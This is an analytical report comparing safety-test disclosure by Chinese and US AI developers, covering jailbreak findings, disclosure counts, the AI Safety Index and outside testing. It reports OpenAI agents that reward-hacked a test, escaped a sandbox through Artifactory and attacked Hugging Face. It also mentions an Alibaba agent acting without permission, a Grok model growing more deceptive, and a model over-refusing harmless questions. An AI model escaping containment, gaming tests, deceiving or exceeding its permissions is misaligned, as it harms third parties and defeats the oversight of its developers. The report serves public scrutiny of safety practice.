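K3's release is closer to the first explanation. The UK and US institutes published their finding about its safeguards on 23 July, and Moonshot released the weights on 27 July, so it had public notice of the weakness, whatever its own tests had found. Moonshot might have thought the release acceptable because the institutes, in the same assessment, rated K3's hacking skills well below the frontier. That would be a defensible decision, but no one could judge it unless Moonshot explained it.

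### Why open weights make the inference harder

Test results for an open-weight model depend on who is running it. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 and added no filter, FAR.AI used DeepSeek's official service for V4-Pro, and other testers rent models from hosting companies, which can add their own filters. Anzen Research, a little-known group that audited Kimi K3, warns that some of its refusal figures reflect the provider's behaviour as well as the model's. A developer's own service may therefore be safe even if the unfiltered weights test badly, and good results from a hosted model may be due entirely to the hosting company's filters.

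Developers can't repair downloaded copies, so a jailbreak that still works on year-old weights isn't evidence of whether the developer wanted to fix it. Testers should try the jailbreak on the official service, which the developer can update, and on the next set of weights. The V3.2 jailbreak's success on V4-Pro does count against DeepSeek, which could have fixed the problem when it trained the newer model.

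Developers who release open weights may have a sensible reason to neglect jailbreaks. If somebody with a few thousand dollars can remove a model's refusals, months of work on strengthening them may achieve little against serious attackers. Removing dangerous knowledge from the training data could do more, because attackers would then have to put it back. Moonshot took this approach to hacking knowledge in K3.1 Pro, saying it wanted to avoid releasing weights that advance the frontier of cyber capability, as The Indian Express reported. A jailbreak test doesn't capture the effect of this work, because it measures whether the model tries to help, not how useful its help is.

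The argument has limits, because many people who might misuse a model don't have the hardware to run an altered copy, and refusals on the official service can still stop them. Moonshot's filtering also covered hacking, but not the biological questions that Mindgard raised. For those, Moonshot would need to show either that K3.1 Pro refuses under attack, which FAR.AI's results contradict, or that its answers wouldn't help anyone make a weapon.

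An evaluator could separate the explanations much better by running the same attacks on a developer's chatbot, API and downloaded weights, then repeating them on the next release. If only the weights failed, the developer would be relying on its filter. If all three failed, and failed again in the next release after the evaluator had reported the problem, the developer could no longer claim to be unaware of it.

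## Counts and grades of public disclosure

Outsiders would need a developer's own dated test results to find out why a model's safeguards are weak. In October 2026, SemiAnalysis, a technology research firm in California, reviewed how often Chinese developers publish such results. The review covers 857 models that Baidu, StepFun and the seven main developers released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. SemiAnalysis found a published safety result for 31 of them (3.6%), according to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*. Only nine models (1.1%) had a published result by launch.

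### What SemiAnalysis counted

SemiAnalysis listed 741 models made for products and 116 research models. It recorded each model's release date, licence and weight availability, then searched model cards, launch notes and technical reports for safety results (Arab 48, *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين*, 2026). To count as a disclosure, a document had to give a figure or a substantive conclusion about a named model. The result could concern harmful output, jailbreaks, privacy, refusals or dangerous capabilities. General claims that a company had trained or evaluated a model for safety did not count. DeepSeek's statement that it does "red team testing" therefore adds nothing to the total, but its R1 report presumably adds one model.

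This count treats a single toxicity score the same as the whole R1 report, so the share of models with a safety result detailed enough to be useful is probably below 3.6%.

SemiAnalysis found no safety disclosure for 813 models. These and the 31 with disclosures add up to 844, and The Indian Express does not explain how SemiAnalysis classed the other 13. They could be borderline cases, such as results that were hard to match to one model. Counting all 13 as disclosures would raise the rate only to 5.1%.

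Timing is a bigger problem. Of the 31 results, 22 came out after launch, too late to help anyone judge the decision to release. Companies that offer a model as a public service in China usually have time to publish results before launch. According to ChinaTalk's *China's AI Landscape*, the state's review of such a service usually takes two to three months, and the company has to finish the model before submitting it. A developer that has been through this review has therefore probably had some test results for months by launch day. A company that only publishes weights doesn't need the review, so it may have no such results.

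The Reuters journalist Baptista stresses in *Selon un rapport, les développeurs chinois d'IA ne publient les résultats* that the count measures what companies disclosed, not whether they tested. SemiAnalysis also cautioned that it could report only on the documents it had searched.

The count's definition may have excluded some useful evidence, such as the reports of misbehaving agents that Colville surveyed in *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity*. DeepSeek's account of its sandboxes covers several generations of models and gives no failure rates, so it would probably not count for any of them.

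### What counts as one release

The 3.6% depends heavily on the denominator, because SemiAnalysis did not extend a flagship's results to the other sizes and versions in its family. A company that releases a model in ten sizes and publishes thorough jailbreak tests of only the largest would score 10%. A competitor that releases one model with one toxicity score would get 100%, although its readers would learn much less. SemiAnalysis warned against using the rates to rank companies on safety because companies name and divide their versions differently.

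Its strict rule is still defensible, because related models can behave very differently. DeepSeek's R1, for example, was far easier to jailbreak than V3 when neither had a filter, so a customer who judged R1 by V3's result would have been badly misled.

The count also gives a minor model from 2021 the same weight as a flagship from 2026. The period starts almost two years before OpenAI launched ChatGPT, when few developers anywhere published safety tests of language models. A company that published no results for its first 90 models and then published results for each of the next ten would still score only 10%. A breakdown by year would show whether any of the nine companies is improving.

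Rough bounds show how much the choice of denominator could matter. Excluding research models raises the rate only to 4.2%, even if all 31 results concern product models. Grouping models into families could raise it more. If families averaged five models and each of the 31 results came from a different family, 18% of families would have at least one result. With ten models per family, the share would be 36%. The true share is probably lower, because a company that publishes tests of one model is more likely to publish tests of others in the same family. Even on these generous assumptions, most families have no published safety result.

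### Recent flagships

Someone choosing a model today will care most about the current flagships. Among the seven main developers' flagships, Kimi K3.1 Pro is the clearest case of a model that came with a safety result, because Moonshot published its hacking scores in October. If it is the only one, the rate is one in seven, or 14%. If the system cards that Tencent promised for Hy4 contain test results, the rate is two in seven. Both rates are much higher than 3.6%, but with only seven models, one document changes the rate by 14 percentage points.

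At least four of the seven flagships came out after SemiAnalysis stopped counting, so this count is newer as well as narrower. Disclosure looks worse for slightly older flagships. In December 2025, Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* criticised the company because the system card for V3.2 mentioned no safety evaluations. It said that skipping such tests would be "extremely irresponsible", but accepted that DeepSeek might have tested the model and kept the results private. That is plausible, since DeepSeek published its R1 tests eight months after the model.

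How to classify a result also matters more in a small sample. Z.ai presented GLM-5's score of 43.2% on CyberGym, a test of finding software vulnerabilities, as a measure of skill. The Future of Life Institute did not accept it as risk assessment. SemiAnalysis's definition includes dangerous capabilities, so another researcher could reasonably count the same score as a disclosure. Counting every hacking benchmark would make Chinese developers look more open about safety whenever they advertised a model's abilities.

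### Tests for the most dangerous capabilities

SemiAnalysis also found that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with public dangerous-capability tests covering cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks. The finding concerns only the most capable models, so a large number of small releases can't distort it. However, a developer with excellent results on only two of the three kinds of test would still not meet the criterion.

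There has since been some progress. The assessment of V4 Pro that DeepSeek commissioned from Concordia AI covers all three risks, but it came out too late to count as a test published with the model.

SemiAnalysis links the lack of tests to China's binding rules, which do not require them. That explains why companies can omit these tests, but not why Moonshot and DeepSeek published some anyway.

The review includes no comparable figure for US developers, so the 3.6% can't show that Chinese companies disclose less than American ones. The same method could also produce a low rate for an American company. Google, for example, publishes the Gemma family of smaller open models alongside its flagship Gemini models, and each Gemma size without its own safety result would lower Google's rate.

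### How the AI Safety Index works

The Future of Life Institute avoids the problem of small models by grading companies, mainly on their flagships. Its *AI Safety Index* of July 2026 uses 37 indicators in six domains:

- risk assessment, which covers tests for dangerous capabilities and testing by outsiders (6 indicators)
- current harms, which covers safety benchmarks, privacy and incidents (9)
- safety frameworks (4)
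- existential safety, or plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities (4)
- governance and accountability, mostly protection for whistleblowers (4)
- information sharing (10)

The institute's staff collected evidence up to 3 June 2026 from public documents and a survey of the companies. Seven experts then graded the companies. They include Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, and Yi Zeng, who heads the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance. Each expert graded only the domains they knew well and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged their grades in each domain and then averaged the six domain scores, on a scale where an A is worth 4, a D is worth 1 and an F is worth 0.

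These are the overall results, with the grades for two of the domains:

| Company | Score | Grade, July 2026 | Grade, December 2025 | Risk assessment | Current harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | C+ | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C | C+ | C |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D | D+ | D- |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | D | F | C- |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | D- | F | C- |
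| xAI | 0.65 | F | D | D- | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D | F | D- |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | Not graded | F | F |

The Chinese companies are in the lower half of the table, but the three companies with an overall F come from the United States, China and France.

The 0.01 gap between Z.ai and Alibaba is meaningless. If five experts graded a domain, a single expert giving a D+ instead of a D would raise the company's overall score by that much. DeepSeek's gap of about 0.4 with the other two is harder to dismiss, because closing it would take dozens of such changes.

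### Changes since December 2025

Z.ai's and DeepSeek's grades are lower than in the previous edition, and Alibaba's is the same. The lower grades don't necessarily mean that the two companies became less careful. The institute added two indicators to the current harms domain, on safety incidents and military use, and a new expert joined the panel. The flagship models had also changed. The July edition assessed DeepSeek on V4, whose technical report includes no safety tests, so the detailed report on R1 did little to raise its grade.

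Alibaba's grade for safety frameworks rose although it still had no framework. In December Alibaba and DeepSeek both received failing grades for frameworks, according to Asia Financial's *Chinese Firms Fare Worst As Study Finds AI Majors Fail Safety Test*. By July Alibaba had a D-, partly because reviewers gave it and Z.ai credit for having dedicated safety teams. They also gave companies without a framework some credit for signing general safety commitments. The higher grade is therefore little evidence of what Alibaba would do if a model turned out to be dangerous.

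DeepSeek may not appear in the next edition. The institute chose companies partly from a public leaderboard of model performance on 11 April. DeepSeek had no model in the top ten then, but the institute kept it for one more edition because of its continued investment. V4 came out after that date and could qualify DeepSeek for the next edition. Dropping DeepSeek would raise the average for Chinese companies even if none of them had improved.

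### A grade for safety or for publishing

The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it is difficult to tell poor transparency from poor safety work, because companies control what they disclose. It can't verify their claims, so it has to assume that official reports are true. A company that publishes nothing can therefore score below one that publishes a lot, even if it tests more carefully.

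The domain grades suggest that the source of the evidence matters for Z.ai and Alibaba. Both got an F for risk assessment, where most of the evidence comes from developers' own reports. For current harms, where outsiders' benchmarks provide much of the evidence, both got a C-, just below OpenAI and Google DeepMind and well above Meta.

Some of those benchmark results are excellent. On HELM Safety, a set of five tests from Stanford University, a preview version of Alibaba's Qwen3.6-Max scored 0.98 out of 1, slightly above OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. Z.ai's GLM-5.1 had the highest score of any model tested, 0.94, on AIR-Bench, which measures how often a model refuses requests that break regulations or company policies.

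GLM-5.1 had the lowest score on XSTest, 0.46, which suggests that it also refuses many harmless questions. If so, its AIR-Bench result is less impressive, because a model that refused everything would get a perfect score on that test.

Qwen also did much worse than Claude on a set of tests from the Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit. Qwen averaged 56 and Claude 35, and lower scores are better. Qwen's average leaves out a test of attacks on agents, for which it had no result. GLM-5.1 scored 76 on that test and DeepSeek's V4-Pro scored 91. If Qwen had scored in that range, its average would have been about 60 to 62.

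The benchmarks also tested newer models than those in the risk assessment domain, which covers Qwen 3.5 Max and GLM-5. A company's overall grade can therefore combine one model's safety results with another model's missing documentation.

Z.ai's F for risk assessment partly reflects its practices rather than a lack of disclosure, since it told the institute that it had commissioned no outside testing before release. It was the only Chinese company to answer the survey. Answering is one of the ten indicators for information sharing, but Z.ai still got a D in that domain, the same grade as Alibaba. Companies therefore gain little in the index by disclosing a gap that others don't mention.

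Several other information-sharing indicators also suit Western companies better, including reporting to a scheme run by the G7, which China doesn't belong to, and signing the European Union's code of practice for AI models. Another indicator, support for a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe, measures a company's policy views more than its openness about tests.

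The institute tries to correct for such differences by giving its experts a summary of Chinese law for each domain. In the December edition, the experts praised China's binding rules on content labelling and incident reporting, which gave its companies "stronger baseline accountability for some indicators", as quoted by Asia Financial. A weakness of this approach is that all three Chinese companies received a "yes" for watermarking in the July grading sheet on the basis of the national standard, without any check of their output. No binding standard covers catastrophic risks, so the tests that companies must run for the internet regulator don't help them in the risk assessment domain.

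### Identical advice and unsupported praise

The Future of Life Institute gives Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek almost identically worded advice: publish a safety framework, do more than defer to the government, and set up a whistleblower policy. Some overlap is natural because all three lack a framework. But readers can't tell from the advice why DeepSeek scored about half as much as the other two, or what DeepSeek should do first.

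The shared wording is also wrong in one case. The advice on whistleblowers says that the companies lack a reporting channel "even absent reported incidents", but elsewhere in the same document reviewers cite Alibaba's retaliation against an employee who had reported a sexual assault. Alibaba still got a D- for governance, while Z.ai, where the reviewers mention no such incident, got an F.

The grading sheet for risk assessment also doesn't support the institute's praise of Alibaba for being open about misalignment. It lists scheming and misalignment tests as "Not Mentioned" for Qwen 3.5 Max, as it does for GLM-5 and DeepSeek's V4.

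The praise may instead refer to Alibaba's openness about an incident in which one of its agents acted without permission. Reviewers mention the incident in the same discussion of current harms and credit the company with handling it properly. Such openness is valuable, but it shows what one agent did on one occasion, whereas a test result would show how often a model behaves that way. The institute could have avoided the confusion by citing the disclosure it meant.

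The *DeepSeek Transparency Report* from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) is easier to check. It puts DeepSeek's explanation of its training data beside links to the source documents and the graders' comments. One comment is that DeepSeek doesn't distinguish between data it collected from the web and existing public datasets. A reader who disagrees can check the same documents to see whether the graders missed something.

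## Comparison with US developers

Overall grades combine many kinds of evidence, so they don't show how much Chinese and US developers publish about the same danger. Earlier comparisons, such as the Carnegie Endowment's study of company pledges, dealt mostly with promises and policies. Siddiqui et al. (2025) compared 44 US and Chinese documents on AI governance, collected in April 2024. They found moderate overlap on evaluations and adversarial testing, but weak overlap on disclosing information. Test results are a better basis for comparison because a company can sign a pledge without running any tests.

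### Eight flagships, four kinds of risk

The Future of Life Institute's grading sheets record what each company had published about its flagship model by 3 June 2026. The four most relevant categories here are help with biological or chemical weapons, help with hacking, "AI research" (the ability to speed up or automate AI development) and "misalignment" (deception, sabotage and similar behaviour). Muse Spark is Meta's model and Grok 4.1 is xAI's.

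| Model | Biology and chemistry | Hacking | AI research | Misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Needs strong safeguards | Similar to Opus 4.6 | Below threshold | Risk "very low" |
| GPT-5.5 | High, below critical | High, below critical | Below high | Slightly worse than earlier models, nothing severe |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Below alert level | Reached alert level, below critical | Below alert level | Below alert level |
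| Muse Spark | High; moderate or lower with safeguards | Moderate | Moderate or lower | Moderate or lower |
| Grok 4.1 | Scores, no risk level | Scores, no risk level | None | Scores, no risk level |
| DeepSeek V4 | None | None | None | None |
| GLM-5 | None | One skill score | None | None |
| Qwen 3.5 Max | None | None | None | None |

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta published tests in all four categories, and xAI in three. The three Chinese companies published nothing in any of the four, apart from the hacking score that Z.ai presented as a measure of GLM-5's skill.

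OpenAI's biology results are an example of a full entry. In one test, the company asked GPT-5.5 three troubleshooting questions about each of 52 laboratory protocols. The human baseline was 36.4%, the 80th-percentile score among twelve people with PhDs who had answered the same questions. Other tests covered virology and the design of DNA sequences, and two outside bodies ran their own tests. OpenAI then treated the model as "High" risk under its framework. Meta could not rule out that Muse Spark would help someone carry out a chemical or biological attack, so it added safeguards before concluding that it could release the model.

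A developer can have a full row even if its tests were weak. Claude Opus 4.7 solved 96% of a set of hacking challenges on the first attempt, so that test can hardly distinguish it from a stronger model, and Anthropic acknowledges that nearly all tests of this type are now too easy for the latest models. Anthropic's conclusion about AI research rested partly on a senior official's judgement that the model was not close to replacing experienced researchers. xAI reported that Grok 4.1 had become more deceptive and manipulative, but the institute found no procedure at xAI for using such results in release decisions.

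Developers have since replaced most of these flagships, and the Chinese rows are no longer completely empty. The assessment that DeepSeek bought from Concordia AI reports results for the August version of V4 Pro on biology, chemistry, hacking and loss of control, and Moonshot has published hacking scores for Kimi K3.1 Pro. Z.ai and Alibaba are not known to have published comparable results for GLM-5.4 or Qwen4-Max. DeepSeek's results came too late to inform the release, whereas a system card is available when customers first decide whether to use a model.

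### What the US tests leave out

None of the nine companies in the index ran a human uplift trial on the flagship the institute assessed. In such a trial, researchers give two groups of people a dangerous task, or a harmless stand-in for one, and let only one group use the AI model. The difference between the groups' results is a direct estimate of how much the model helps, which question sets can't provide.

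US developers have taken part in such trials with older models. Anthropic ran one on Claude Opus 4.6, in which specialists with PhDs worked out how to reconstruct a difficult virus. Panoplia Laboratories tested whether models including Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro helped novices with physical laboratory work more than the internet alone did. OpenAI has not mentioned a randomised trial since the release of GPT-5. For Opus 4.7, Anthropic relied on automated tests and on red-teaming by nine biology experts and two chemistry experts. This is quicker than a trial, but red-teaming by experts can't show what a novice would achieve.

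The grading sheets also show that OpenAI and Meta published no separate evaluation of whether their models could manipulate people, although Anthropic and Google did. No company, American or Chinese, had hired independent experts to check its dangerous-capability tests and the conclusions it drew from them. The US lead is therefore in publishing, and in most cases readers still have to trust the company that ran the tests.

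### Who gets to test a model before release

Outside testers can reduce that dependence if they see the model early enough. The institute collected these details from system cards and its survey:

| Developer and model | Outside testers | Deepest access | Longest continuous access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Opus 4.7 | UK AISI | Unreleased version with visible reasoning | Not stated |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | UK AISI, CAISI, Apollo Research, SecureBio, Irregular | Version without refusal training or filters | 2 to 3 weeks |
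| Google DeepMind, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Apollo Research, Dreadnode, Vaultis | Filters switched off | 2 to 3 weeks |
| Meta, Muse Spark | Apollo Research, Irregular, Scale AI and others | Version without refusal training or filters | Not stated |
| xAI, Grok 4.1 | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Z.ai, GLM-5 | None | None | None |
| DeepSeek, V4 | No public mention | No public mention | No public mention |
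| Alibaba, Qwen 3.5 Max | No public mention | No public mention | No public mention |

The version without refusal training matters because testers can't tell whether a model that refuses a dangerous task could do it. If it can, someone who later finds a jailbreak could use that ability. Testers of Chinese open-weight models can remove the refusals themselves, but only once the weights are public.

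Two or three weeks is a short time to examine a model that can work on its own for hours, and the developers set the terms. OpenAI's testers need its approval to publish findings from before release. OpenAI has the final say over its system card, as Google DeepMind does over its summaries. Both companies pay testers, though they state that payment never depends on the result. The two government institutes and METR had no financial ties to OpenAI. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a general problem, since developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of any assessment that uses non-public information.

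Concordia AI had better publication terms from DeepSeek than OpenAI gives its testers, because DeepSeek could not revise or veto the findings. An ideal arrangement would give testers the early access OpenAI provides and the freedom to publish that DeepSeek allowed.

OpenAI's testing was also poorly timed. Its outside testers finished only after employees were widely using GPT-5.5 within the company, while Meta's tests were complete before broad internal use. A model with access to the company's code and computers can do damage before its public release, so testing may come too late to protect the developer even if it protects customers.

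As of June 2026, none of the three Chinese companies in the index was publicly known to have used outside testers before release, though DeepSeek and Alibaba may have done so privately.

China also lacks an obvious body to test frontier models independently. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) found that the main job of CnAISDA, China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes, was to represent China abroad, and that it was not set up to do such testing. Shanghai AI Laboratory has the technical skill, but there is little public evidence that it has legal authority to demand early access to other developers' models, according to *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), a set of reports from the World AI Conference in Shanghai.

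There have been partial exceptions since June. The UK and US institutes tested Kimi K3 in July, after Moonshot launched it but before the company published the weights. MiniMax has promised an outside review of M4 before releasing its weights, and ByteDance plans to seek independent testing. MiniMax's review could be the first publicly known case of one of the seven main Chinese developers arranging outside tests before releasing weights.

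US developers also pay outsiders to find faults. Anthropic offers up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak, and OpenAI offered $25,000 to the first person whose jailbreak could get GPT-5.5 to answer five biology questions. Google pays up to $20,000 for faults in its AI products. Meta's programme covers only privacy and security flaws, and xAI's excludes model behaviour. The institute found no public programme at DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba. Anthropic and OpenAI require participants to sign confidentiality agreements, so the public learns little about the models from these programmes. But outsiders can use them to report faults, and a similar programme at Moonshot would have helped Mindgard, whose emails to the company went unanswered.

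### Frameworks, teams and dissent

All five US companies in the index have published a safety framework, and none of the three Chinese companies has. But the US frameworks have become weaker. Anthropic replaced its promise to pause unilaterally with a promise to consider pausing, depending on what competitors do. OpenAI's framework lets it adjust its requirements if a competitor behaves less carefully. The institute's reviewers concluded that Google DeepMind had effectively voided its earlier commitment to pause, and that Meta had also retreated. If each company may relax its rules because another has, one careless developer can lower the standard for all of them.

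A weakened framework is still more useful to outsiders than no framework. The reviewers could criticise Anthropic because they could compare the old and new versions of its framework, which they can't do for Z.ai.

Frameworks also need someone with the power to enforce them. OpenAI has a Safety Advisory Group, but the company's leaders can override it. The Future of Life Institute could not establish which body at Google DeepMind can stop a release without the chief executive's agreement. At xAI, it found no defined decision-maker and no evidence of a meaningful safety team. ByteDance has named the head of its new alignment department, and Z.ai has described its Safety Center, so both have disclosed more about their safety staff than xAI has. For the first time, xAI also did not answer the institute's survey. The institute's *AI Safety Index Report* (2025), published in December, credited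 both xAI and Z.ai with sharing more about their risk assessments than before, but xAI's overall grade has since fallen to an F.

Safety staff can be of limited use if they risk their jobs by disagreeing. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a breach of trust over sensitive information. They dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety, according to the Associated Press. Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, one of OpenAI's outside evaluators. OpenAI denies that the dismissals were about safety or speaking out.

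Outsiders can't tell which account is right without seeing the messages. If Korbak's account is right, other employees may become reluctant to tell evaluators about problems, which would make OpenAI's external testing less reliable than the list of testers suggests. OpenAI and Anthropic are the only companies in the index that have published a whistleblowing policy, but a published policy doesn't guarantee that a company will treat its staff well. Nobody has reported a similar case at DeepSeek or Z.ai. That could mean their researchers are content, or that they have no safe way to complain.

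### The break-in at Hugging Face

The most serious known containment failure happened at OpenAI, which scored highest in the index for risk assessment. In July 2026, it was testing how well its models could hack, using exercises such as ExploitGym, on which DeepSeek later reported scores for V4.1-Flash. The agents ran in a sandbox without internet access, and OpenAI had disabled some safeguards to measure the models' full ability.

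In May, AI agents used Artifactory, a program that supplies software packages to other computers, in unexpected ways to send one another messages. In early July they compromised it and caused an outage. They then reached the internet by exploiting a separate, previously unknown flaw in the program. From there they attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, using login details that other organisations had left exposed. Most of the activity came from an unreleased OpenAI research model, but GPT-5.6 Sol was also involved.

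OpenAI's agents were trying to solve a test when they broke out of an isolated environment and into another company's systems. Colville notes that OpenAI identified reward hacking as a main cause. Xiaomi's and DeepSeek's agents looked for answers in much the same way, but no Chinese developer has reported an incident like OpenAI's.

Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July. It had already reported the attack to the police without knowing who was responsible (Booth, 2026, *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*). Its co-founder, Clement Delangue, had suspected a leading AI lab because the agent was so sophisticated (Outlook Business, *OpenAI Admits Its AI Model Hacked Hugging Face During a Security Test*). OpenAI publicly identified itself as the source on 21 July, five days after Hugging Face's announcement. Given the police report, OpenAI also had good reason to expect that investigators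 might trace the attack to it.

The case is thus weak evidence that US companies volunteer bad news, but better evidence of how much they may disclose once an incident is known. OpenAI followed up with a technical report that describes the misuse of Artifactory in May and early July, identifies the kinds of models involved and sets out changes to its security, training and monitoring.

The Standard reported that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, to analyse the intrusion because more tightly restricted US models were less useful for the work. GLM-5.2's tendency to comply with hacking requests, which looked like a fault in foreign safety tests, was an advantage here.

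OpenAI's agents have caused at least one other reported incident. Australia announced that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health portal, according to The Indian Express. In that case, too, the information came from the victim.

A broader comparison also favours US companies on disclosure. The American Security Project's *AI Threat Reporting Practices in the U.S. and China* (2025) reviewed 30 companies and found that 60% of the US companies and none of the Chinese ones published detailed information about new risks involving their products or users. The group presents its findings in the context of military rivalry with China, and its standard must have been narrow or strict, because DeepSeek had published R1's jailbreak results three months earlier. Still, the standard alone probably doesn't explain such a large gap.

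### Do Chinese companies tell the regulator instead?

One explanation is that Chinese developers answer to officials and so have less need to answer to the public. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) made this argument when it gave Zhipu and DeepSeek failing grades. It noted that China already regulated advanced AI, and that self-governance and information-sharing were much less prominent in Chinese corporate culture. Under the various laws that apply, a provider can be fined up to 50 million yuan or 5% of turnover, or lose its licence.

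This explains why companies don't publish results on political content and the other hazards that the filing tests cover. A company has already shown those results to the regulator, which can block its service, and publishing them might embarrass both. The same reasoning doesn't explain the empty cells in the comparison above. No binding national rule in China defines how a developer should assess frontier risks, so the regulator may never have asked for results on bioweapons or automated AI research. Some companies may have submitted such results voluntarily, but nothing public suggests that this is common.

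The two countries' rules on reporting incidents are more alike than this explanation implies. California requires large developers to report an incident within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and New York's law sets a 72-hour limit for reporting safety incidents, according to Zhang and colleagues. Developers send these reports to state authorities, and Chinese developers likewise report incidents to Chinese authorities.

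### Do US laws explain the difference?

The laws differ in what they require developers to publish. California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. By the time they release a new frontier model, they must also publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 impose similar duties. From 2028, Illinois will also require a yearly audit by an outside firm with no financial interest in the developer, and the developer must publish a redacted copy of the audit report.

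These laws can't have created the gap, because US companies published system cards and frameworks before any of them took effect. xAI's card for Grok 4.1, for example, dates from November 2025. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, found that the state bills that became law were the modest ones that mirrored what the industry already did. The laws probably matter more for the future. A company that published voluntarily could stop when the results became embarrassing, but California law now forbids this. The laws might keep US disclosure from falling to Chinese levels.

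### Were the Chinese models too weak to need testing?

A developer whose model is well behind the frontier can reasonably argue that the leaders have already tested more dangerous systems. Neo Research estimated that DeepSeek's V4 Pro was three to six months behind Anthropic's Mythos in hacking, according to The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*. The UK institute estimated that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind the closed ones.

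If that lag were the reason, Chinese companies would publish the same tests as US companies, a few months later. DeepSeek released V4 in April 2026. Seven months before that was September 2025, and by November even xAI was publishing biology and hacking results for Grok 4.1. DeepSeek's technical report for V4 includes no such results. The lag could explain less thorough testing, but not the lack of any. It is also a poor reason to skip testing open-weight models, since a model that is second-best at hacking may still be the best a criminal can download and modify.

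### Are staff and computing power too scarce?

Several people in the Chinese industry told Graylin that US restrictions on chips make models less safe, because laboratories with too little computing power test less thoroughly. Chinese laboratories do have a shortage of computing power. Chinese accelerators are about two generations behind the leading foreign ones, and engineers spend time adapting models to them that they could spend on other work. The people making this argument also want the restrictions lifted, so they have a reason to stress it.

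Computing power is a more plausible limit on alignment research, which may require training a model several times, than on basic safety tests. One unit of DeepSeek's platform runs about 3 million sandboxes a day. Anthropic's test of whether GLM-5.3 could attack the Chrome browser took 410 attempts. Even if each attempt used 100 times as much computing power as an ordinary sandbox, the test would use less than 2% of that unit's daily capacity. Concordia AI and Fangcun, which have far fewer resources than Alibaba, ran broad sets of tests on DeepSeek's models from outside the company.

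A shortage of specialists is harder to rule out as an explanation, especially for biological risks. But a company doesn't need more staff or chips to publish tests it has already run, such as the evaluations of self-replication and hacking that DeepSeek reportedly kept private. xAI has plenty of computing power, yet its published tests are the least extensive of the five US companies'.

### Do open weights change the incentives?

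A developer that publishes its weights has less to gain from testing for misuse, because users can remove any refusals it adds. Outsiders will also test the model for free. A published result showing that the model can help with an attack might even attract attackers.

The French developer Mistral offers some support for this explanation. It also publishes weights and has no safety framework, and its flagship's row in the grading sheets is as empty as DeepSeek's, though Mistral doesn't answer to a Chinese regulator or share Chinese corporate culture. However, Mistral also trails the frontier and has less money than the US leaders, so its case can't separate the effect of open weights from the effects of those other causes.

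Open weights may weaken the incentive to test, but they don't determine what a Chinese company discloses. If they were the main reason for limited disclosure, companies would publish more about the models they keep closed. ByteDance has kept Seed 2.1 closed and Alibaba has kept Qwen4-Max closed, yet neither company is known to have published dangerous-capability results for these models. Moonshot, by contrast, published hacking scores for Kimi K3.1 Pro before releasing its weights.

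### Safety as compliance

Graylin and colleagues report that Chinese frontier labs generally treat safety as a compliance obligation rather than a research priority of their own. Clement Neo of Neo Research told the South China Morning Post that Western labs such as Anthropic have invested heavily in alignment research, while Chinese labs have concentrated on capability scores.

This explanation fits more of the evidence than the others do, and it fits both open and closed models. Chinese developers run the tests the regulator demands, study the reward hacking that spoils their training, and publish little about dangers that neither the government nor customers ask about. The main exceptions are DeepSeek's report on R1, DeepSeek's payment for Concordia AI's assessment, and Moonshot's hacking scores, none of which the known rules required. They are recent, so they could be the start of a change.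 Graylin's co-author Paul Triolo saw signs of one at the Shanghai conference, where Xi Jinping spoke about keeping AI safe and Chinese evaluators had become much more visible.

New rules would help test the explanation. A draft standard in Shanghai already lists deception, self-replication and help with biological weapons among the dangerous abilities of large models, though its detailed requirements cover only cyberattacks. The planned national standard for agents will be mandatory. If Chinese developers produce good tests for these risks soon after a regulator asks for them, a lack of demand probably held them back more than a lack of chips or staff. The public would see the results only if the rules also required companies to publish them.
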